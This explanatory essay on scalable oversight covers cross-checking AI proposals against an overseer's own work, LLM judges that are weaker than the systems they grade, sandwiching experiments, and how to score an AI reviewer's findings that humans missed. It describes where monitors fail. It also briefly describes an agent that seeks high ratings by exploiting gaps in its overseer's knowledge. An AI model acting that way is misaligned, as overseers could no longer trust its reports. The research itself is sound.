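# Checking AI proposals that have no counterpart in the overseer's own work

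## When does comparing an AI's work with the overseer's own work stop helping?

When an AI system drafts a contract, reviews a piece of software or runs errands on a computer, somebody has to accept or refuse the work. This *overseer* may be a person, a team, or a weaker AI model that people have put in charge of checking. A *proposal* is anything the system submits for acceptance, whether an answer, a finding, an action or a plan. An overseer who knows the task better than the system does mostly needs time and attention to check a proposal. Checking is harder when the proposal comes from a *stronger system*, one that is better at the task than the overseer.

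An overseer can check an AI system's work by doing the same task and comparing the results. This is a *cross-check*, like having a second accountant add up the books or a second radiologist read a scan. The overseer has to do a full day's work for every day's work checked, and that alone now restricts the method's use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. A cross-check also can't assess anything that only the system produced, because the overseer has nothing to compare it with.

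### How a cross-check works

The overseer does the task without looking at the system's output, so that neither result influences the other, and then pairs up the items in the two outputs. A proposal's *counterpart* is the item in the overseer's output that it can be compared with. Pairing takes some judgment, since two reviewers may describe the same fault in quite different words. A proposal that agrees with its counterpart is a match, and one that contradicts it is a conflict, for example when the overseer's total for an invoice is $410 and the system's is $460. A proposal with no counterpart is an *unmatched proposal*, and the cross-check can neither confirm nor contradict it.

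Conflicts are useful because at least one party must be wrong and the overseer knows where to look. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this to two AI models that have answered the same question. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every concrete conflict, records which side has the stronger argument (or a tie), and then decides whether to change its answer. This requires two positions on the same point, so if the overseer took no position, there is nothing to compare the system's position with.

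Unmatched proposals come in three main forms. A *novel action* is a step nobody anticipated. For example, an office manager asks an AI agent to free up space on a full server, expecting it to delete temporary files, and the agent proposes moving ten years of archives to a different storage company. An *extra finding* is something missing from the overseer's list, as when an editor has marked the errors in a lease and the system adds that clause 14 contradicts clause 3. An *unprecedented plan* is one that the overseer can't compare with a plan of their own or a past case. For example, a town that wants less traffic might receive a proposal to stagger the opening hours of every school and large employer for a decade, which no similar town has tried.

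Even among people, one reader often raises problems that another did not list. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) cites an analysis of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, in which 73% of the weaknesses that reviewers identified were missing from the papers' own limitations sections, although the authors knew their work better than anyone. Some of those criticisms were presumably mistaken, but their absence from the authors' lists does not help identify which ones.

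### A worked example

Suppose an overseer lists 10 issues in a document, and the system lists 14 in the same document. Eight of the system's issues match ones on the overseer's list, and six have no counterpart. The overseer wants to know the system's *precision*, the share of the issues it reported that are real, and its *recall*, the share of the real issues that it reported.

If the eight matches and *k* of the six unmatched issues are real, the system's precision is (8 + *k*) / 14. The table gives this precision for three values of *k*. Its last two columns also assume that all ten of the overseer's issues are real and that the document has no issues both parties missed.

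| Real issues among the six unmatched | System's precision | System's recall | Overseer's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| 6 | 100% | 87.5% | 62.5% |

In the top row, almost half of the system's reports are false alarms, and the overseer has missed nothing. In the bottom row, the system makes no false reports, and the overseer has missed more than a third of the real issues. Both lists stay the same from row to row, so the cross-check alone cannot show which row is correct, or how competent the system and the overseer are.

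The range also widens as the system reports more issues that the overseer didn't find. With *m* matches among *n* reported issues, precision lies somewhere between *m*/*n* and 100%. If the system had listed 40 issues with the same eight matches, the bounds would be 20% and 100%. The overseer therefore learns least from a cross-check when the system reports many more issues than the overseer found, since either a much better reviewer or a much worse one could produce that result.

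Even the lower bound rests on the assumption that matches are real. Two reviewers can make the same mistake, and then it passes as agreement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens when two AI models judge the same true-or-false claims. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ for the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

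*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is what correlated errors add. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the less accurate model also made all of the more accurate model's errors, they would both accept 5%, ten times as many, without either model becoming less accurate. Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. This maximum is for single claims and does not carry over directly to lists of issues. If it did hold for the eight matches above, three of them would be false, and the system's lowest possible precision would drop from 57% to 36%.

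In that study, using a checker from a different model family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure taken from the models' internal activations, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Disagreement seems to be more informative than agreement. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, a model of the same size from another family exposed wrong answers as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, where models must recall an answer instead of choosing one, stronger checkers did better. A cross-check can therefore work well without a superior overseer, at least where both parties must pick from the same short list of options, so that the AI cannot propose something with no counterpart in the overseer's own work.

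### Producing and checking are different abilities

An unmatched proposal is one the overseer did not produce, but the overseer may still be able to evaluate it. An editor who overlooked a misspelled name, for example, will recognise the error once someone points it out. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong, divides tasks into those people can do themselves, those they cannot do but whose results they can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. A fourth group is tasks people can do but whose results they cannot evaluate.

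| | The overseer can check it | The overseer cannot check it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer could have produced it** | A correction to a misspelled name | A new diet, which takes a minute to invent and years to test |
| **The overseer could not have produced it** | The prime factors of a very large number | A policy plan for the next thirty years |

Factoring is the standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check, and Rickard (2022), in *Hard to Compute, Simple to Verify*, notes that public-key cryptography depends on it. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, while checking the proposal "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. For a number hundreds of digits long, the search is infeasible in practice, but a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant. The overseer may also want to know that the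 factors are prime. Proving this is laborious for large numbers, but Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, explains that whoever does the work can supply a certificate that others can verify quickly.

The diet example comes from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which also describes tasks where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, more or less requires adding them again. A cross-check is the only way to check such tasks. The policy plan is the worst case, because the overseer could not have written it, its effects will take decades to appear, and by then nobody will know what would have happened without it.

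A task's place in the table can change. Wei points out that preparation makes checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths contest and a good set of test cases does for a program. Similarly, Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as AI safety research, and that people may be better at judging cryptography only because they have put more work into it so far. If so, people's inability to check a proposal today is partly due to how little work has gone into its field.

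A reported error is also easier to check than a claim that there are no errors. Cook observes that one can prove a solution exists by producing it, whereas proving that none exists raises the question of whether anyone has looked hard enough. In the marked-up lease, the overseer can read clauses 3 and 14 to see whether they clash, but has no particular clause to check when told that the lease contains no further errors.

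Researchers disagree about how much of the work that matters is easy to check. The alignment researcher Jan Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that judging work is easier than producing it in many of the areas that matter, and counted alignment research among them. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* disagrees, arguing that most household goods are bad in ways that buyers do not notice or know to look for, and that research people delegate to AI would have the same problem. The essay concedes that delegation would make perfect sense if verification were generally easy, so the dispute is mostly about whether it is. The examples favour Leike where a flaw is plain once someone points to it, but favour the essay where a buyer could look straight at the flaw and not see why it matters.

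Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes how an overseer can fail to supervise even a less intelligent agent. The agent tries to earn high ratings, which lead to good actions only if the overseer estimates an action's real value about as well as the agent could. An overseer who did not do the agent's work may lack a fact that the agent learned while doing it.

### Why a blanket rule does not work

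An overseer who has six unmatched issues and no time to check them might adopt a fixed rule, such as treating everything unmatched as wrong. Under that rule, the system in the worked example scores 57% in all three rows of the table, and the overseer throws away up to six real issues. The rule also penalizes a system for finding real issues that the overseer missed. A system that reports exactly the overseer's ten issues gets a perfect score, while one that reports those ten and five more real ones gets 67%. Training on such scores would push a stronger system to reproduce the overseer's list, including its oversights, so the system would add only speed.

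Suppose instead that the rule treats everything unmatched as right. The score is now 100% in every row, and it would stay at 100% if the system added sixty invented items to its list. When the rule applies to actions, the consequence is worse than a bad score, because the agent is allowed to do anything its overseer didn't think of. Benchmark designers face the same choice whenever a system reports an error that isn't in their answer key.

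As a compromise, the overseer could assume that a fixed share of unmatched proposals is right. If the overseer knew from experience that half of them usually are, the system's estimated precision would be 11 out of 14, or 79%. This may be good enough for grading a system, but the overseer still wouldn't know which three issues to fix. For a plan without precedent, the overseer would also have no experience on which to base the share.

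### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching experiment

Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues introduced it as the problem of making limited human supervision go further in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues instead defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

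Their paper also reported an early experiment in *sandwiching*, a method that Cotra proposed and named in 2021. Researchers choose a task where a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people must get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a system stronger than any human, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

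Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using published answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong, and another 100 without it. One group answered questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark and had five minutes per question, too little time to read the 5,000-word story it was about.

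| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People who could not have answered many of these questions themselves still managed to sort the model's good answers from its bad ones, and did better than they or the model did alone. They asked about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer, and requested quotations that they could look up in the story. Having no answers of their own to compare with the model's did sometimes leave them overconfident. When the pooled vote on MMLU reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time. The experiment was small, with results from four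 people per task after the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer does in real use.

Later work has used the same design with different models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), Zhou, Xi and colleagues asked simulated non-experts to commission websites from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The users chose between or ranked small options, one part of the site at a time, and the system assembled the specification so that they did not have to write it. With GPT-5, the finished specification met 67% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a stronger model's answers without giving the correct answer or a final judgment, and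 the stronger model learns from what it can do with the comments.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI lab using this kind of scalable oversight protocol in production. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that labs increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

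## Can an overseer judge an answer it could not have given?

An overseer with no answer of their own can still read a proposal and decide whether it looks right, as participants in the sandwiching experiment did. In most research, the overseer is a language model acting as a *judge*, which reads a question and an answer and gives a verdict. Researchers test judges on questions that have a *reference answer*, one they treat as correct. In these experiments, judges do worse on questions they cannot answer themselves, even though checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Some of the most striking figures exaggerate the difference.

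### Questions the judge got right and wrong

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judge models on 21 tasks, including exam questions, school mathematics and writing. Each judge answered the questions itself and also marked three other models' answers as correct or incorrect. They then scored each judge's marking separately for the questions it had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

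On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.75 on questions it had answered rightly and 32.74 on the rest. All 11 judges showed a gap in the same direction. The score is F1, which combines the precision *P* and recall *R* of the judge's "correct" verdicts:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A judge with no ability could produce a gap of this size. Suppose it accepts every answer, and a share *b* of the answers is right. Its recall is 100%, its precision is *b*, and its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). If 80% of the answers are right, it scores 89, and if 20% are right, it scores 33. The true shares in the two sets may not have been 80% and 20%, but they probably differed in that direction, because smaller models tend to miss the questions that a very large model gets wrong. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest judges, had the highest score of all 11 on the MMLU Pro questions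 it missed, at 54.89. This is more likely because it misses easier questions, which the other models often get right, than because it is the best judge of things it doesn't know.

Real judges also lean towards accepting answers. The share of MMLU Pro answers that Llama 3.1 405B marked correct was 20 percentage points above the true share, and the other judges overshot by 11 to 22 points. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested for the same problem in three languages. Even on MMLU Pro questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers.

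To remove the effect of the answers being judged, Lin and colleagues calculated a *partial correlation*. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge answered it rightly, *J* be 1 if the judge's verdict was right, and *A* be 1 if the answer under judgment was right. Each variable is otherwise 0. The partial correlation between *G* and *J* is

*r*(*GJ*|*A*) = (*r*(*GJ*) − *r*(*GA*) *r*(*JA*)) / √((1 − *r*(*GA*)²)(1 − *r*(*JA*)²)),

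where *r*(*GJ*) is the ordinary correlation between *G* and *J*, and so on. The subtraction takes out whatever link exists only because both variables go along with *A*. Across 11 judges and three datasets, the result was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5.

The conclusion that judging ability is "largely independent" of the ability to answer seems too strong. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, the partial correlation between the two was 0.28. In a simple case where a judge can answer half of the questions, a correlation of 0.28 is consistent with verdicts that are right 85% of the time on those questions and 60% on the others, a difference that would matter to an overseer.

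### Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which a judge gains nothing by accepting every answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, taking about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark, and experts graded 1,200 answers from six models. The judge then saw pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. The table gives its agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

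| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions it had answered wrongly. Every pair contained exactly one right answer, so a difference in the share of right answers can't explain the drop. GPT-4o's not knowing the answers may not fully explain it either, because the missed questions were presumably harder and their wrong answers may have been more convincing. GPT-4o still did better than chance on these questions, but Phi 4 did not.

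An expert's reference answer recovered most of the loss. It helped small judges so much that Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one. The reference has to be correct, but an expert does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after experts had confirmed them. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a reference that people had edited to be subtly wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice. The researchers reviewed the GPT-4-written references for their 40 MT-Bench questions and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

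Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge should be trusted only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. An overseer checking a proposal with no counterpart in its own work can't answer the question itself, so it would need someone else to supply the reference.

### Using the judge's own answer as the reference

A judge can use its own answer as a reference. Lin and colleagues had each judge compare the other models' answers with the one it had given earlier. The partial correlation between answering ability and judging ability rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They recommend the method when no better reference is available, because a team can then choose a judge by how well it answers questions.

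A higher correlation means that the verdicts depend more on whether the judge's own answer was right, which does not in itself make them better. On MMLU Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly, and the researchers expect this threshold to vary between datasets. They warn that a judge with a wrong reference may penalise a right answer for failing to match it. In the table above, GPT-4o's agreement on questions it had answered incorrectly fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when it used its own answers.

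A judge that cross-checks a system's answers against its own, and accepts only those that match, rejects right answers wherever its own answer is wrong. These are the questions on which the overseer most needs the system. Suppose the judge is right on 60% of questions and the system on 90%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The judge then accepts 54% of the system's answers and rejects 46%. It rejects 40% of the system's right answers, and 78% of the answers it rejects are right.

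Judges may work out their own solution without being told to. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with no reference answers. On harder problems, the models accepted fewer of the right solutions, while their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. The models tended to solve the problem themselves while checking, and many of the wrongful rejections contained mistakes from their own solutions.

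The damage is worse when a team uses a weak judge's answers to compare several strong systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the ranking can come out exactly reversed. For example, suppose a judge is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and two systems are right wherever the judge is right. System A is right on 80% overall and system B on 95%. System A differs from the judge only on the 10% of questions where it corrects the judge, so it scores 90% against the judge's answers. System B corrects the judge on 25% and scores only 75%, because each correction is counted as an error.

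A less artificial test used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank the ten best models on MMLU as of July 2024. The judge was 79% accurate, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order, though not reversed.

### When a correct reference does not help

A good reference is useful only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones, such as another person's name. They told 13 judge models to grade answers solely by agreement with the reference. Half the answers agreed with it, so guessing would score 50%.

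On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference they were given. Accuracy barely changed when the false reference matched the judge's own mistaken belief, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions when they had no reason to disagree. A firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

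These references were false, so a judge that overruled one often had the facts right. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges correctly overrule a bad reference. The concern is that a judge with a firm but mistaken belief might overrule a good reference in the same way, and an expert's reference is most valuable where the judge is mistaken. Newer models have much less trouble with this. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test. The ordinary version of Qwen 3 30B lost 49 points, while the version trained to reason at length lost 14.

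Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when a task has many acceptable outputs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in summaries of news articles. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. The difference probably arises because good summaries can include different facts, and a judge may mistake a fact missing from the reference for an error.

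### Judging a stronger system

Lin and colleagues chose judges that were mostly stronger than the models they judged. Their results are therefore weak evidence about an overseer who faces a stronger system, and there are reasons to expect that overseer to do worse. Zhou and colleagues found that the better a model was at solving problems, the harder its errors were for other models to detect. They also found that a more capable checker made little difference on easy problems, helped steadily on those of medium difficulty, and helped on hard problems only once it passed a certain level of capability.

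Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed only the checker. Small models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker examined the reasoning behind each and could overturn the majority vote. The table shows how checking changed the share of correct final answers, in percentage points.

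| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| The model that wrote the answers | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

Models checking their own work approved the reasoning about ten times as often as the independent checker did, so their approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The researchers had predicted both outcomes from the rule that a verdict should overturn the vote only if it is strong enough evidence to outweigh the vote's record of being right. The same reasoning applies to an overseer deciding whether to reject a system's answer. Suppose a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the system is right half the time, 80% of the answers the judge rejects are wrong, and the overseer should listen to the judge. If the system is right 90% of the time, the judge rejects 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones out of every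 100, so most rejections are mistakes. The judge is equally good in both cases, so as a system improves, its judge must get better at telling right answers from wrong ones to remain useful.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so these models must have rejected more bad steps than good ones. They could therefore find some of their own mistakes.

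How well a model can check an answer also depends on the type of task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models check more accurately on tasks they also solve more accurately, but that some tasks, including Sudoku and 3SAT, are easier to check than this pattern would predict. 3SAT is a logic puzzle about finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. In both puzzles, a checker can test a proposed solution against the rules one at a time.

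### The most that a weaker judge can save

A team deciding whether to use a system often wants to know how accurate it is overall. Experts could grade a random sample of its answers, but their time is expensive. A cheaper plan is to have a judge model grade a very large sample and experts grade a small one, then use the small sample to correct the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues found that this saves at most half of the expert grading if the judge is no more accurate than the system.

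Let *s* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s̃* be the judge's verdict on the same scale. Experts and the judge both grade *n* answers, and the judge alone grades *N* more. The corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is

(average of *s̃* over the *N* answers) + (average of *s* − *s̃* over the *n* answers).

The second term measures how far the judge's grades run too low or too high, which removes the bias. If the judge is unreliable, this estimate can be noisier than the experts' grades alone, so the method takes a weighted average of the two. With the best weights and a very large *N*, the variance of the result is

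(1 − ρ²) Var(*s*) / *n*,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Expert grades alone would give Var(*s*) / *n*. The judge therefore makes each expert grade worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) grades, and the researchers prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

The remaining step is to show that a weaker judge's ρ² cannot exceed one half. Let *b* be the share of answers the system gets right. The theorem assumes that the judge's accuracy is at least one half and at most *b*. A judge that accepted every answer would have accuracy *b*. Relative to that baseline, each wrong answer a judge rejects adds one correct verdict, and each right answer it rejects removes one. A judge with accuracy at most *b* must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

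Suppose the system is right on 900 of 1,000 answers. The most informative judge that the assumption allows rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each expert grade is as useful as 1.8 grades without the judge, and 556 expert grades are as useful as 1,000. In general, the best-case factor is 2*b*, where *b* is the system's accuracy, so it approaches two as the system approaches perfection. Most judges fall well short of this. In the researchers' experiments on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

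The theorem also assumes that graders mark each answer either right or wrong, that the sample is random, and that the method uses no information about the judge except its verdicts. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat, but the researchers prove a similar limit of two for that case. In their tests, dividing the questions into groups and correcting the judge within each group rarely saved more than half.

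The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A critic might help the judge make fewer mistakes.

Skipping the expert grades altogether is risky even when the judge seems good. A judge whose verdicts are correct 85% of the time can misstate a system's accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it can reliably rank two systems only if their true accuracies are more than 30 points apart. To reliably rank systems 2 points apart in that case, it would have to be correct more than 99% of the time.

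Later work tries to make the judge more useful by using extra information about it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Dorner and colleagues' proof does not cover methods that start with reliable limits on those rates. But such limits usually come from tests on earlier systems, and if a stronger system makes errors that are harder to spot, the judge will accept more wrong answers than those tests suggested.

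## What should be done with findings that the overseer missed?

An AI reviewer is most useful when it reports problems its overseer did not know about, but a cross-check can't assess these extra findings. The best evidence on how many of them are real comes from code review and scientific peer review, which both keep written records of human reviews. In code review, programmers comment on a colleague's proposed change, called a *pull request* on GitHub, before it goes into the program. In peer review, experts comment on a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Researchers can run an AI reviewer on the same material and compare its comments with the human ones. Scientists in one large study checked the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had made and judged 82% of them correct.

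### Three ways to score an extra finding

People who score an AI reviewer against human comments can count each extra finding as a false alarm, set it aside, or have someone judge it on its merits. Judging takes by far the most work, so many researchers avoid it.

Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, counted AI comments that matched no human concern as false alarms. Wu ran Claude Opus 4.7 as ten reviewers with different specialities on 20 computer architecture papers from Wu's own submission history, then compared the comments with the reviews those papers had received. The AI comments matched 85% of the human concerns on average, including 139 of the 145 that Wu's pipeline classed as major. An average of 29 comments per paper, ranging from 4 to 54, matched nothing. Wu concedes that many of these may be valid concerns that the human reviewers never wrote down. Nobody checked,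 so the resulting precision of about two thirds measures how often the AI agreed with the reviewers, and the share of comments that were right could be much higher.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests, sorts AI comments into three classes. A *confirmed* comment raises the same underlying issue as a human comment. A *plausible* comment is a correct observation about the code shown that no human reviewer made. A *fabricated* comment refers to code that the AI was not shown, or says something false. Suppose the human reviewers commented only that a function crashes on an empty list. An AI comment about that crash is confirmed. A comment that the function also never closes its file is plausible if it is correct, and a comment about an error in a function that doesn't exist is fabricated.

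The benchmark's score subtracts 0.25 times the share of comments that are fabricated. Plausible comments carry no such penalty, but the score drops slightly when they exceed 70% of the total, which discourages a reviewer from adding many unconfirmed comments to a few confirmed ones. Even below that level, plausible comments lower the score a little, because one small part of it is the share of all comments that are confirmed.

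This separates invented problems from real ones that the humans missed, whereas Wu's method counts both as false alarms. On a sample of 100 pull requests, the share of fabricated comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The separation depends on how accurate the judge is, in this case GPT-5.2. Kumar applied the written rules to 30 of the cases it had judged, without seeing its verdicts, and reached the same answer on 25. A second judge model agreed with GPT-5.2 on 79% of 127 comments. The judge also sees only a short extract of the code, and one rule treats any mention of code outside that extract as fabricated. This rule would be unfair to a reviewer that can open the whole project.

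*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using bugs that were known in advance. The OpenAI researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Raters could then easily use the description to tell whether a critic model called CriticGPT had found the bug. CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the humans spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code.

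The key covered only the planted bugs. When CriticGPT reported something else, raters had to decide whether it was a real bug, a quibble or an invention. McAleese and colleagues warned that contractors might struggle to check obscure claims. Raters also agreed less with one another when they had no description to refer to. This mattered because CriticGPT's extra findings could be valuable. It identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless.

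CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, since current code reviewers can open the whole project and run the program. Testing them on known bugs still has the same limit. OpenAI's researchers gave a later reviewer more time to think and measured how many previously confirmed issues it found, but noted that they could not use this test to determine whether any new findings were correct.

### What people found when they checked

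The most thorough check is by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with up to three official human reviews of each, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. The AI reviewers could read the supplementary files and the authors' code, and each made at most five criticisms per paper. The researchers split all the human and AI reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists from matching subfields rated whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were, and then the evidence behind those that mattered at least a little.

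About 26% of the AI criticisms (95% confidence interval: 16% to 35%) had no similar criticism in any of the human reviews. The table compares these criticisms with the rest.

| Rating of AI criticisms | No human counterpart | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Highly significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
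| Correct, highly significant and well evidenced | 48.1% | 54.8% |

Criticisms that no human had made were somewhat less likely to be important than those a human had also made, but the difference in correctness was small enough to be due to chance. Knowing whether a human had made the same point therefore barely helped predict whether it was right.

Measured precision depends heavily on how unmatched criticisms are scored. Out of 100 AI criticisms, about 74 had a human counterpart, and 62 of those were correct. The other 26 had none, and 21 of those were correct. Judging every criticism on its merits gives a precision of 84%, while counting the unmatched ones as false alarms gives 62%. Excluding the unmatched ones also gives 84%, but only because the two groups were about equally accurate, which nobody could have known without judging both.

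Human experts would do even worse if extra findings counted as errors. On average, only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper, so about three quarters would count as errors.

In a physics paper about using neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons, GPT-5.2 found a problem that no human reviewer raised. It compared an equation in the text with the paper's algorithm and the released code. The equation had separate terms for the two kinds of electron spin, but the algorithm multiplied two identical terms, so a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code, because it takes too long.

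Other criticisms were wrong despite looking well supported. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation and a passage correcting for it. GPT-5.2 asked for a particle physics paper to include details that experiments at CERN normally keep internal. The details were missing, but a specialist would not have expected them. An overseer could settle the first complaint by reading the manuscript carefully, but would need to know what is normal in the field to settle the second.

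Even expert verdicts on single findings are uncertain. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness for 86% of them. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, because most criticisms were correct and the raters would often have agreed by chance. A measure less affected by such lopsided ratings gave 0.82.

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller check of code review. Experienced software engineers read 150 comments from 11 AI review tools alongside the full code change, without seeing how the developer had responded. They rated 36 comments accurate, 80 partly accurate and 34 inaccurate. Some comments were rated only partly accurate because the code the engineers saw included later fixes, which had removed problems that were real when the tool commented. For this reason, the researchers counted 55 of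 the 80 as real issues. Together with the 36 accurate comments, that makes 91 real issues out of 150, or 61%.

The 61% depends heavily on that adjustment. It would be 24% if only the fully accurate comments counted, and 77% if all the partly accurate ones counted as well. The sampling error on the 61% is about eight points either way. The sample also included comments on problems that human reviewers may have raised, so the 61% describes AI comments in general rather than extra findings.

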